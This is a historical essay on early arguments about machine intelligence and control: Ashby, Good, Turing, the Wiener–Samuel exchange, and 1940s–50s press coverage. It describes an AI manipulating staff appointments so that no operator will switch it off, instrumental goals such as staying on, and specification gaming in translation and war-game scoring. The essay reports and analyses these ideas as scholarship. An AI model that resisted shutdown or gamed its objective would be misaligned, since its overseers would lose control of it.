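Ashby developed the argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), starting with an analogy to physical power. A workman's muscles provide about a tenth of a horsepower, but with machinery he may command a thousand horsepower, 10,000 times as much. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would raise an IQ of 100 to a million. Looking for exceptionally clever people would achieve far less, since tests found very few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200.

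#### Selection in two stages

Ashby took intelligence to be the power to select the right answer, because producing answers is trivial. He imagined an equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from 50 letters and signs. There are 50¹³ such strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can specify the equation. Air molecules turn left or right after each collision, and someone could read these turns as binary digits. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they also produce every wrong equation. A child who learns mathematics writes fewer kinds of formula than one who doodles, because the first child has learned which to reject.

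If a designer builds a machine to do the selecting, it might seem that the machine can select only as well as he can. Ashby answered with a telephone call. Suppose he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green. Choosing one of two possibilities takes one bit of selection. His secretary then has to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

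Both of them have selected Green, but the secretary selected him from far more possibilities, so one person's small choice has led to a much larger one by another. Ashby wanted a designer to use his own limited selection in this way, to build something that would do most of the selecting for him.

His example of a problem worth solving was the economy. The designer names the conditions he wants:

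- fewer than 100,000 people out of work
- fewer than ten violent crimes a week
- an income of more than £500 a year for every family

He then builds a selector and connects it to the economy. The selector lets random changes through while any condition fails and blocks them once all the conditions hold, so the economy and the selector can come to rest together only then. The homeostat used the same principle on its magnets.

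Ashby proved that if the process settles down, it settles where the conditions hold. But the theorem does not say how long this will take. He considered a problem with 1,000 parts, each of which could take 100 values. There are

100¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

combinations, and testing one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. If the right value of each part can be found separately, however, there are only

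100 × 1,000 = 100,000

tests to make, and at one a second they take a little over a day.

How long a search takes then depends on how far the problem can be split into parts that can be solved separately. Ashby saw reason to believe that social and economic problems can often be split this way, because many of their variables stay constant for long periods, but he conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately. He listed other ways to shorten a search. One was to search a model instead of the real thing, as astronomers did when they found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper. Another was to move by small steps when small changes have small effects, as aircraft designers often can.

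He was less careful with chess. He gave each side ten pieces with six possible moves each, and calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would take nearly a billion billion years to find White's best two moves, allowing for two by Black. But he assumed that all ten pieces move at once, whereas in chess only one moves at a time. With 60 choices at each turn, there are 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which the machine would check in 13 seconds. The mistake does little harm to his argument about economies, where everything does move at once.

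Ashby made a strong case that designers can build machines to find answers they could not find themselves. This supports opacity and, to some extent, generality. His selector also has the means to act, because it is connected to the economy and works by changing it. But the designer still decides what counts as an answer, and the selector will not add a requirement the designer left out. For example, an economy under a permanent curfew could satisfy all three of Ashby's conditions.

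In his 1956 paper, Ashby presented the amplifier as a remedy for a loss of control that had already happened. He wrote that people had built "a civilization beyond our understanding" and were finding that it was getting out of hand.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Ashby's amplifier may find a better economy, but it doesn't improve itself, because it searches for the next one by the method its designer gave it. Good asked what would happen if machines took over designing machines.

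In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good argued that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and he considered it important to give them the aim of serving people.

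Good set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

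#### The learning network

Good expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network whose parts worked in parallel. The parts would need an enormous number of connections, which he suggested tiny radio transmitters and receivers might provide. The network would also control an ordinary computer.

Good adapted a theory by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how a network might hold meanings. Hebb had proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together become an assembly, which can keep firing as a unit after the stimulus has ended. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller groups of cells that several assemblies can share. For instance, the assembly for "dog" might share a subassembly with the one for "cat", so activity in the first makes activity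 in the second more likely. Such a network could build its own features from experience, which Samuel's program could not do.

Learning plays a different role in Good's argument than in Turing's. It brings the first machine to the level at which it can design other machines, and after that the explosion depends on design. A machine that could not learn would start the explosion just as well if its makers had somehow given it enough engineering skill.

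#### Do the returns diminish?

The main objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine starts at a level of 100, the first redesign adds a gain g, and each later gain is k times the one before. After n redesigns the total gain is

g (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is less than 1, this total never passes g / (1 − k). With g = 10 and k = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the machine never gets above 120. If k is 1.1, the gains keep growing, and after 50 redesigns they add up to more than 11,000.

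Turing had applied the same idea to thoughts in 1950, when he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance from a neutron entering a small pile dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Good's argument holds only if k is at least 1, or stays close to 1 for a long time, and he does not establish this by saying "unquestionably".

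The evidence of the period was mixed. Samuel's program improved quickly and then stuck below master level. In Ashby's arithmetic, testing combinations a million million times faster left his search as hopeless as before, so raw speed may not help. Finding a way to split the problem, however, cut the search to about a day. Samuel's program could not find a better way to represent draughts, but a machine that designs machines would be searching for that sort of improvement.

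Good's argument could also hold if returns diminish, because the ceiling they set may be very high. With g = 100 and k = 0.9, each gain is smaller than the last, but the machine still approaches 1,100, eleven times its starting level. His argument required only enough growth for a machine to surpass people, and nobody in 1965 had measurements that could settle whether machines would improve that much.

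#### A docile machine

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because it relies on the machine for advice about its own control. People could trust that advice, and perhaps use it to control less docile machines later, only if the machine were already docile. Its makers would therefore have to make it docile without its help. Good wrote much more about how the machine might store meanings than about how anyone would make it docile.

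Good's 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### Could people cut the power?

Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", which would work only if people recognised those moments. Wiener's warning about fast machines is a reason to doubt that people would.

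Good argued in 1970 that the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. His argument applies even if the operators know. The machine's owners would already have to take its advice about staff, which they might well do after it had advised them well on other matters. It could then favour candidates who were unlikely to cut the power. Each appointment might look sensible by itself, and the owners might notice nothing until no operator was willing to switch the machine off.

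Ashby had used a similar case to illustrate amplification. When the directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, they select the person who will do the rest of the selecting. In Good's story the machine gets the personnel manager's job, and the people it appoints include those who are supposed to control it.

The story still assumes that the machine has a purpose. A machine that can manipulate appointments will do so only if its aims give it a reason to stay on. Intelligence alone does not provide that reason, but an unfinished task might, because a machine without power cannot finish it.

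The owners could also give the switch to people whom the machine had no part in choosing, and have them practise using it. Turing's mechanic comes close to this. He works apart from the schoolmaster, and he can return the machine to an earlier state as well as keep it running. But the owners would give up the machine's advice on a decision they care about, and a competitor who accepts that advice may get better staff.

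Even independent operators would have to weigh the harm of a shutdown. If a hospital relied on the machine to diagnose patients, cutting the power might kill some of them that day, while the danger of leaving it on might still be only a suspicion.

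## Can a machine that learns escape the intentions of its programmer?

Someone who can switch a machine off has to know when to do it, which depends on how well people can foresee what the machine will do. Many people thought foreseeing this was easy, because they believed a machine does only what its programmer tells it to do. Wiener attacked this view in *Science* in May 1960, and Samuel defended it there four months later. Both had in mind the draughts program that had learned to beat Samuel.

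### Lovelace's objection

The view goes back to Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

In 1950 Turing treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines can think. He replied that she had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but this did not mean that nobody could build one. Any digital computer can do the work of any other if it has enough storage and time, so a large enough version of Babbage's Analytical Engine could have run a program that learns, which is more than Lovelace claimed for it. It would have been slow, at about a hundredth of the Manchester computer's speed by Turing's estimate.

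Some people took the objection to mean that a machine never does anything new. Turing replied that the same might be true of people, whose original work may grow from what their teachers taught them. Others took it to mean that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing said that machines often surprised him, mainly because he calculated hastily. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget that he had only assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

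Turing expected critics to say that these surprises reflected no credit on the machine, and they may be right, since the mistakes were his own. But someone controlling a machine may be too late to stop it if it does something unexpected, whether or not it was being creative.

Turing thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption, that anyone who knows a fact sees at once everything that follows from it. A simple rule about whole numbers shows why this is wrong. The rule is to halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps and never goes above 40. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule contains only what its author put there, but he would have to work through it to find out what happens to 27.

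When Turing set the terms of his imitation game, he wanted to allow a machine that works even though its engineers cannot properly describe how, because they built it largely by experiment. Engineers who work this way may get the machine they want without knowing what they have ordered it to do.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener adapted his article from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He thought people had become complacent because of a popular version of Lovelace's view, that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. They assumed that they could therefore always step in and change what a machine does. Wiener thought this was wrong because, even if people can in principle understand every machine they make, they might do so only years after it has finished its work.

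Learning makes this delay longer. After a draughts program has revised its own weights, its designer still knows how it revises them but may not know why a particular weight has its present value. Wiener argued that the designer and operator then lose effective understanding of many of the steps that lead to the machine's conclusions. He also expected engineers to add further levels, at which a machine would revise how it revises its policy. Each level would draw on a longer record of the past, so anyone checking the machine would have more to study.

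Speed makes it even harder for an operator to intervene. By the time a driver sees a wall and reacts, the car may already have hit it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot sense the position of his body. The patient cannot stand because he does not know when he is falling. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but not know he should use it until it is too late.

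The machine pursues its purpose exactly as people stated it. Wiener illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200. He gets the money as compensation after machinery kills his son at work.

From these steps Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, because it acts too fast and its actions cannot be undone, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". A slower machine, or one whose mistakes people can repair, gives them time to correct a badly stated purpose. Wiener's conditional conclusion is more careful than his remark in the same article that Butler's catastrophe, the dominance of machines, was coming "nearer and nearer".

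Wiener had made the point about literal obedience before he had a learning program to worry about. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes an article he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. This applies even to machines that never learn, but learning makes it harder for people to notice in time that they asked for the wrong thing.

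#### The price of a delay

Wiener's bottle factory aims for maximum output, and the owner finds out too late that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener gave no other figures, but simple ones show how the delay does the damage. The loss is

(bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × cost per bottle × days of delay

Suppose the factory makes 120,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each and sells 100,000. It loses $2,000 a day on bottles that nobody buys. After 180 days it has 3.6 million unsold bottles, which cost $360,000 to make. An owner with $300,000 in reserve would have run out of money on day 150.

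Now suppose another factory learns. It makes 110,000 bottles a day in the first month, and each month it finds a way to make 10,000 more a day. Sales and costs are the same.

| Months before the owner notices | Loss at the factory with fixed output | Loss at the factory that learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| 3 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| 4 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
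| 6 | $360,000 | $630,000 |

After a month the learning factory looks safer than the other, but it uses up its owner's reserve a month sooner. An early inspection can mislead an owner who assumes the factory will keep running as it does now. Either owner could save himself by counting the bottles each week, because the stock is easy to see and the factory is slow enough to stop.

#### The war game

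A machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles leaves much less time. Wiener thought governments would quite likely use learning machines for this and were probably already using machines that do not learn. A learning machine could not practise on real nuclear wars, because they would probably wipe out humanity before it had learned enough. It would have to learn from a war game whose rules for victory people had written.

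Suppose the game gives 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and takes away 10 for each base lost. One plan destroys eight bases and loses two bases and no cities, so it scores 60. Another destroys ten bases and loses three bases and 20 cities. It scores 70, so the machine chooses it. If the designers take away one point for each city lost, the second plan drops to 50 and the machine chooses the first. This fix is easy once the designers have thought of cities, but it doesn't cover anything else they left out.

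In 1964 Wiener added that the rules of war games always lag behind the facts, and that nobody had the experience to correct the rules for nuclear war. No one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so people could only guess at the damage. He suspected that generals and missile companies would favour low estimates, because a war that destroyed everything would leave the generals without a purpose and the companies without a market. If so, a bad scoring rule might survive because it suited them, as well as because nobody had thought it through.

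#### Danger without malice

Both machines do as they are told. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he asked, and the war machine loses the country by winning the game. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine Fortune, listed the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster together as forms of an old fear that man-made devices might destroy people. Wiener's argument resembles only the apprentice's story, because the broom carries on with the job the boy gave it, while Frankenstein's monster turns on its maker.

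The machines do not need to be cleverer than people either. The factory, for example, only has to be good at making bottles. Wiener pointed out that a machine can outperform people at a task by being faster and more precise, without being more intelligent in any way. He thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level for a long time at least.

### The clever slave

Wiener also thought that machines would become harder to control as they became more intelligent, and he explained this with a paradox about slavery. He argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him and also obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that in ancient Rome many clever Greek slaves had ended up directing their less intelligent masters.

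A machine can escape its programmer's intentions without rebelling. Suppose a Roman landowner asks his slave what to plant. The slave knows far more about farming and recommends olives, for reasons the landowner cannot judge. If the landowner agrees, the slave has in effect decided what the estate will grow, even though the landowner is still his legal master. If the landowner refuses, he wastes the knowledge that made the slave useful.

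The paradox fits awkwardly with the bottle factory, which goes wrong because it is too subservient. A clever slave would have told the owner that nobody was buying the bottles. A more intelligent machine might therefore be less likely to follow a foolish order literally, as long as it understood what the owner wanted and acted on that. But the owner would then depend on judgements he could not check. Wiener described both dangers without saying how to balance them.

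Wiener returned to the subject of obedience in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. He criticised "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they obey without objection. A master who wants such a servant also gives up any warning that he is making a mistake. Wiener thought that some of these people hoped to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that seemed objective. He compared this with giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges.

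### Asking for the right thing

*God and Golem, Inc.* also defines learning. For Wiener, a system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones learns if it adjusts how it does this to perform better by some criterion of merit. A draughts program, for example, turns the position on the board into a move, and its criterion is winning.

Somebody has to supply that criterion. Draughts makes this easy, because players always know who has won, even if they don't know how to win. Wiener contrasted it with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody could learn to win that game, because winning has no fixed meaning. Most human purposes fall between draughts and the Queen's croquet, so people must turn them into something a machine can score before it can learn them.

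People seldom have to foresee every step of what they do. They start with a rough idea of what they want, see how things are going, and change course when they dislike the result. Wiener described this as feedback that goes through the person. When the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the designer has to foresee every step. Wiener wrote that he would hate to take the first ride in a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells, unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

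#### Failing safely

Engineers could already guard against some unexpected failures. They can often design a pump, for example, so that if it is going to break, it empties itself of water instead of exploding. Wiener accepted that such "failsafe" designs were useful, but only against a danger somebody had already recognised. The pump's designer knows that pressure can burst it. Fitting every machine in the bottle factory with a device that stops it when it overheats would not prevent the factory from bankrupting its owner, because that could happen with the machines running at a normal temperature.

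The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard. A limit on how many bottles the factory can make in a week would cap the owner's losses even if he had never thought about overproduction. Limits on what a machine can do protect people against some dangers they haven't imagined, but also make the machine less useful.

#### A human critic

Wiener's most practical suggestion concerned translation, which both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to automate. A machine could learn to translate only if it had a way to tell a good translation from a bad one. He proposed a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates the Danish back into English, and a person who knows English checks whether the result is equivalent to the original.

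Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that returned every text unchanged would pass it without producing a word of Danish. Researchers now call this specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that its author did not want.

Wiener did not expect linguists to write a complete set of rules for good translation in the foreseeable future. He preferred to have an expert translator act as critic and teach the machine as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. Later the machine might need only an occasional refresher course. The expert could catch the machines that return their text unchanged, because she would look at the Danish. This puts a person back into the feedback, but the machine can then learn only as fast as she can read. If the machine later works alone, nobody will check the translations it makes after her last lesson.

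### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints his central argument that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. Samuel held that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

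Samuel agreed with Wiener that people should give a machine the purpose they really want. Someone who wants his house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit in the morning should not set the thermostat to 32. But once he has set it to 70, he can go to sleep, because the furnace will not decide that 32 would be better. Samuel thought that comparing machines to slaves failed for the same reason, since a machine lacks the needs and will that a slave has.

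He also rejected Wiener's claim that learning takes away the designer's understanding, arguing that a machine's conclusions were only the logical consequences of its program and its data. This was the mistake Turing had described ten years earlier. The 111 steps from 27 down to 1 are logical consequences of a rule that a child can follow, but a child who knows the rule does not necessarily know the steps.

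Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The second option would not have troubled Ashby, who thought that the brain works like a machine. Wiener did not have to choose between them, because his bottle factory has no will and would be just as dangerous to its owner whether or not people have free will.

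The thermostat is a convenient example for Samuel because its purpose is a single number and the owner knows what 70 degrees feels like. Nobody knows in the same way what winning a nuclear war game would be like. A thermostat can also only turn the furnace on or off, whereas a machine that can choose among many ways to reach its goal may find one that its owner would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

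Samuel held to his position in *Artificial Intelligence*, where the abstract of Samuel (1962) calls artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and presents it as a way to give machines the tasks that ought to belong to them. His employer, IBM, sold computers and had an interest in reassuring people. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over the world. But IBM's interest doesn't make Samuel's argument weaker, and he knew his own program far better than Wiener did.

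### What "subsidiary intentions" concedes

Samuel's description of where a machine's intentions come from leaves something out. In a learning program, the derived intentions depend on the programmer's purpose, on his rules, and on what happens to the program:

learned behaviour = rule (purpose, experience)

Samuel wrote the rule and fixed the purpose of his draughts program, but he did not choose all of its experience. If two copies of the program played different opponents, they could end up with different weights and choose different moves in the same position. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is true only if the opponents' moves count as something put in, in which case part of the input does not come from the programmer.

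Even when a machine's experience is controlled, the intention behind the machine can go wrong at more than one point. The owner of the bottle factory wants a profit, but he asks for maximum output. The factory might respond with a plan to run all night, cancel repairs and fill the car park with crates. Samuel could trace each part of the plan back to the instruction and rightly say that the factory had not developed a will of its own. But the owner did not want crates in the car park, and he may discover them only after the fact.

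Samuel therefore conceded much of what Wiener's argument requires when he allowed for "subsidiary intentions." A machine could then act on aims that no person chose directly, provided that they followed from aims someone did choose. Samuel did not show that the programmer would approve of these aims or know about them in time. Some of them, such as staying switched on, might help with almost any purpose. Later writers called such aims instrumental goals, and Samuel's account does not rule them out.

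Wiener overstated his case in a different way. In 1960 he wrote that draughts programs that learn "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. His evidence was that they could beat their programmers, which doesn't show that the programmers had lost control. Samuel could stop his program, change its weights, or give it new features, and the program never determined what counted as winning.

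In 1964 Wiener considered the objection that the designer builds in any unexpected intelligence the machine shows. He accepted that this was true in one sense, but argued that the designer had not foreseen all of the machine's new habits. A designer who had foreseen them would have beaten the machine easily, but Samuel lost to his own checkers program fairly consistently for a considerable period.

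This inference is too quick, because Samuel could have known every weight in the program and still lost to its faster calculation. Wiener also reported that Samuel could beat the program again after some more instruction and practice, so its advantage did not last. The losses do suggest that Samuel could not foresee the program's moves well enough to answer them, though in draughts the only consequence was a lost game.

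Samuel better explains where a machine's goals come from, but Wiener gives the better account of how little their origin guarantees about what the machine will do. A programmer can be the source of everything a machine does and still be surprised by it, just as a legislator can write an entire tax law without foreseeing how people will avoid the tax.

#### Samuel's second thoughts

More than twenty years after the exchange, Samuel wrote comments for P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He thought that people who took Wiener's side did science a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

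In the same comments, Samuel quoted Wiener's earlier view that machines do not threaten people through a will of their own. In 1952 Wiener saw the danger as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel granted that computers had become far more complex since then, but called Wiener's conclusion "still valid". He seems to have added this endorsement on reflection, since the draft he wrote a day earlier (Samuel, 1981, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*) quotes the same passage without endorsing it.

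Samuel contrasted his conclusion with Wiener's later writing, but it describes the bottle factory well. The owner makes an ordinary human mistake, and the factory carries it out at a scale he could not have managed by hand. Samuel and Wiener agreed that the fault lies with people, which Samuel took as a reason not to blame machines and Wiener as a reason to be careful about what people ask machines to do.

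Samuel cited the great deal of good computers had done as evidence that the fears were unjustified. But most computers in 1981 ran programs that did not learn, and people could usually check the results before acting on them. Wiener had warned about machines that learn, act quickly and do things that people cannot undo. Few such machines were in use, so twenty years without a disaster was weak evidence about their safety.

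### Evidence that could settle the dispute

It is hard to think of anything a computer could do that would count against Samuel's claim about intentions, because the claim does not predict how a machine will behave. Samuel can trace any output to the program and the data, and he has already set malfunctions aside. Only a machine acting on an aim that came from neither would count against him, and a machine that follows its program cannot do that.

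Wiener's claim about foresight is easier to test. Researchers could show designers a program and its training record, ask them to predict what it will do in new situations, and then run it. They could also put operators in charge of a simulated factory and measure how often they stop it before the damage becomes irreversible. Wiener would be wrong about machines that had learned a great deal if designers could usually predict their behaviour and operators could usually intervene in time, but right if people could explain the behaviour only afterwards.

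Samuel's experiments offer a little evidence for each side. He could read the program's weights and correct its erratic learning, but he did so by studying games it had already played. That works well in draughts, where he could always start another game.

An article in Creative Computing (1977), an American magazine, rejected the idea that a programmer can accurately predict what his program will do. According to the article, people who believe this ignore how complex the processing in a learning machine can become.

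In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the American philosopher James Moor (1979) used Samuel's program to ask what would show that a computer makes decisions well. He argued that the program really does make decisions, even though people use it to do so, because it considers possible moves, weighs them and picks one. Voters likewise use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. In Moor's view, people who hand a decision to a computer also hand over control, whoever wrote the program.

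Moor thought that the evidence required of a computer should depend on the kind of decision it makes. In draughts the standard is clear, so a long record of wins against many opponents is enough, even if the program cannot explain its moves. When people disagree about which decisions are correct, a record is weaker evidence and the computer's reasons matter more. A machine that decides when to fire missiles can build up a record in war games, but not in the real wars that would show whether the games had scored the right things. Its designers would therefore have to rely on its reasons, and Wiener doubted that they could follow those reasons in time.

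Samuel's argument was about machines that follow rules a programmer has written, and he acknowledged that neural networks might be an exception, because nobody would know their internal connections or be able to predict their exact behaviour. The largest networks of 1960 were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, so he did not consider them a threat. If practical machines of this type ever appeared, he wrote, people would have to examine them much more closely than either he or Wiener had done.

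## How did the press and fiction present the danger?

Wiener and Samuel argued in a journal read mostly by scientists. Other people learned about thinking machines from newspapers, magazines and stories, whose writers rarely explained how a machine could learn. These writers often gave machines a will or a grudge that engineers had not built into them. They wrote much less about why a machine's owners might fail to understand it or give it the wrong purpose.

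### Lord Mountbatten's electronic brain

On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, a British admiral who had trained as a wireless specialist, told about 450 radio engineers and guests at the Savoy Hotel in London that it now seemed possible to develop an "electronic brain". It would control machinery as the back of the human brain controls breathing and balance, taking in information about the machinery and adjusting it in keeping with "the overall directions given to it by man". *The Journal of the British Institution of Radio Engineers* (1946) printed his speech.

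Mountbatten's main example was ENIAC, an American computer with 18,000 valves that could work out the path of a shell in four seconds, a job that took a mathematician about ten days. He added that engineers were designing machines to exercise "choice and judgment", and that one of them could play mediocre chess, but he did not describe a machine that learns.

"Choice" meant something modest. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a study of BBC talks about mechanical intelligence, describes one that Sir Charles Darwin gave nine days after the speech. Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, was director of the National Physical Laboratory, and he explained that its planned computer, the ACE, could do one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it was not. Jones finds no anxiety about the machines in this talk.

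In his speech, Mountbatten made two of the six assumptions in the early argument, speed and means. He said the brain would work fast and control machinery. He rejected the idea that nobody could correct the machine, saying it would obey orders "even at a distance". He did warn of disaster, but he blamed people. He thought the Industrial Revolution had released new forces before humanity was ready to control them, and he told scientists to stop denying responsibility for what they discovered.

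The next day, the Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) reported that man already had an electronic brain at his disposal. It kept the speech's passages about obedience, but the copy later reproduced on a website for the phone company Orange omits the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and the warning of disaster. The Press, the newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that had published Butler's letter about machine supremacy 83 years earlier, also covered the speech in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). Its report did not mention Butler or any danger of machines taking over, and ended with Mountbatten's criticism of scientists.

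Douglas Hartree, a physicist who worked on computers, disliked the new name. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes the letter he sent to The Times that week, in which he wrote that the machines could do only "precisely what they are instructed to do". Most later reassurances made the same argument.

### Memory-monsters and serfs

Some newspapers soon became more alarmed. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects phrases from the late 1940s and early 1950s, including a warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Other articles predicted that people would become "degenerate serfs" or die out as victims of their own inventions. When the National Physical Laboratory showed the press a pilot model of the ACE, one report called it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The collection does not name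 the newspapers, so it is hard to tell how common this language was.

Press coverage of EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge University, shows how inaccurate such language could be. *Mechanical Brain* (October 1947), a newspaper report from London, announced that the mathematician Maurice Wilkes had finished the machine. It said EDSAC had 25 times the capacity of an American machine and could solve problems "too complicated for the human mind". According to Jones, EDSAC did not run until May 1949.

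Another early report, which the South China Morning Post reprinted in *Slice of Life*, suggests where the figure of 25 came from. EDSAC would hold 500 numbers of ten digits, while the American machine held 20:

500 / 20 = 25

The article called this store of 5,000 digits a "memory-monster". It also quoted Wilkes as suggesting that the machine might solve economic and philosophical problems too hard for people. If the quotation is accurate, the exaggeration began with Wilkes, who was building the machine.

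Like Wilkes, the British brain researcher W. Grey Walter promised too much. In February 1948 he told BBC listeners about a mechanical tortoise he planned to build. Jones reports that it was supposed to moan in cold weather, prefer women to men and give intruders electric shocks. The tortoises Walter built could steer towards a light and work their way around obstacles, which was impressive for such simple devices but much less than he had described.

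The predictions about serfs assume that machines would have their own purpose and that people would be unable to correct them. A machine's ability to store more numbers is no reason to believe either assumption, and the newspapers themselves had added the idea that the monster had a will.

Other journalists made fun of the idea. The Spectator (1949) called "mechanical brain" a misnomer and joked that people should keep the "monster" quiet by making it multiply ten sets of ten figures by nought. The Science News headline *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949) repeated Hartree's point. In The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), the Harvard computer builder Howard Aiken insisted that the machines "can't think any more than a stone", but Wiener saw a startling similarity between them and the human brain.

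These replies were fair descriptions of the computers of the time, but they didn't address Wiener's worry about people giving machines the wrong instructions.

The New York Times nearly published that argument in 1949. According to Pessimists Archive, an editor asked Wiener to describe the coming machine age, rejected his first draft and asked for another. The new draft already included the factory that bankrupts its owner and the war won "on points". The editor then wanted to combine the two drafts, but Wiener declined because it would take too much coordination, and the newspaper did not run the piece.

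### A machine in search of comfort

In 1949 Time told its readers that ordinary calculating machines "merely take orders", while Ashby's homeostat acted on its own when its situation changed. The magazine called the machine "comfortable" when its four magnets were centred and "uncomfortable" when they were not, and said that an uncomfortable machine began to work out how to become comfortable again.

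The homeostat did restore its own balance, but it did so by blind search, and its discomfort was only a displaced magnet. The language of comfort, which the magazine attributed to Ashby, describes the machine's behaviour quite well. It also makes the homeostat easier to imagine as an animal, and an animal in discomfort may attack whoever is disturbing it.

Time did not suggest that the homeostat was dangerous, and noted that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower also respond to changes around them. The article used only one of the six assumptions, purpose, and only in the weak sense that the machine had a state it returned to. Ashby added that the method for making such a machine play chess was "now clear", which was a bold claim because the homeostat could not remember which of its own settings had worked.

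### Frankenstein and the perceptron

In July 1958, the US Navy used marked cards to demonstrate the perceptron, a machine that could store what it learned. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence. The Navy also expected them to recognise people and translate speech instantly. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) sets phrases like these as verse, including "call out their names".

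On 13 July the newspaper followed with the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The headline was partly right, because the perceptron adjusted its own weights, but people chose the cards, ran the trials and decided what counted as success.

The Navy had also promised a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". This phrase confuses the two meanings of "unsupervised", which are learning without being given correct answers and running without a person in charge. Rosenblatt was in charge even of the experiment in which the network received no correct answers, but newspaper readers had no way to know this and could reasonably picture a machine left to itself.

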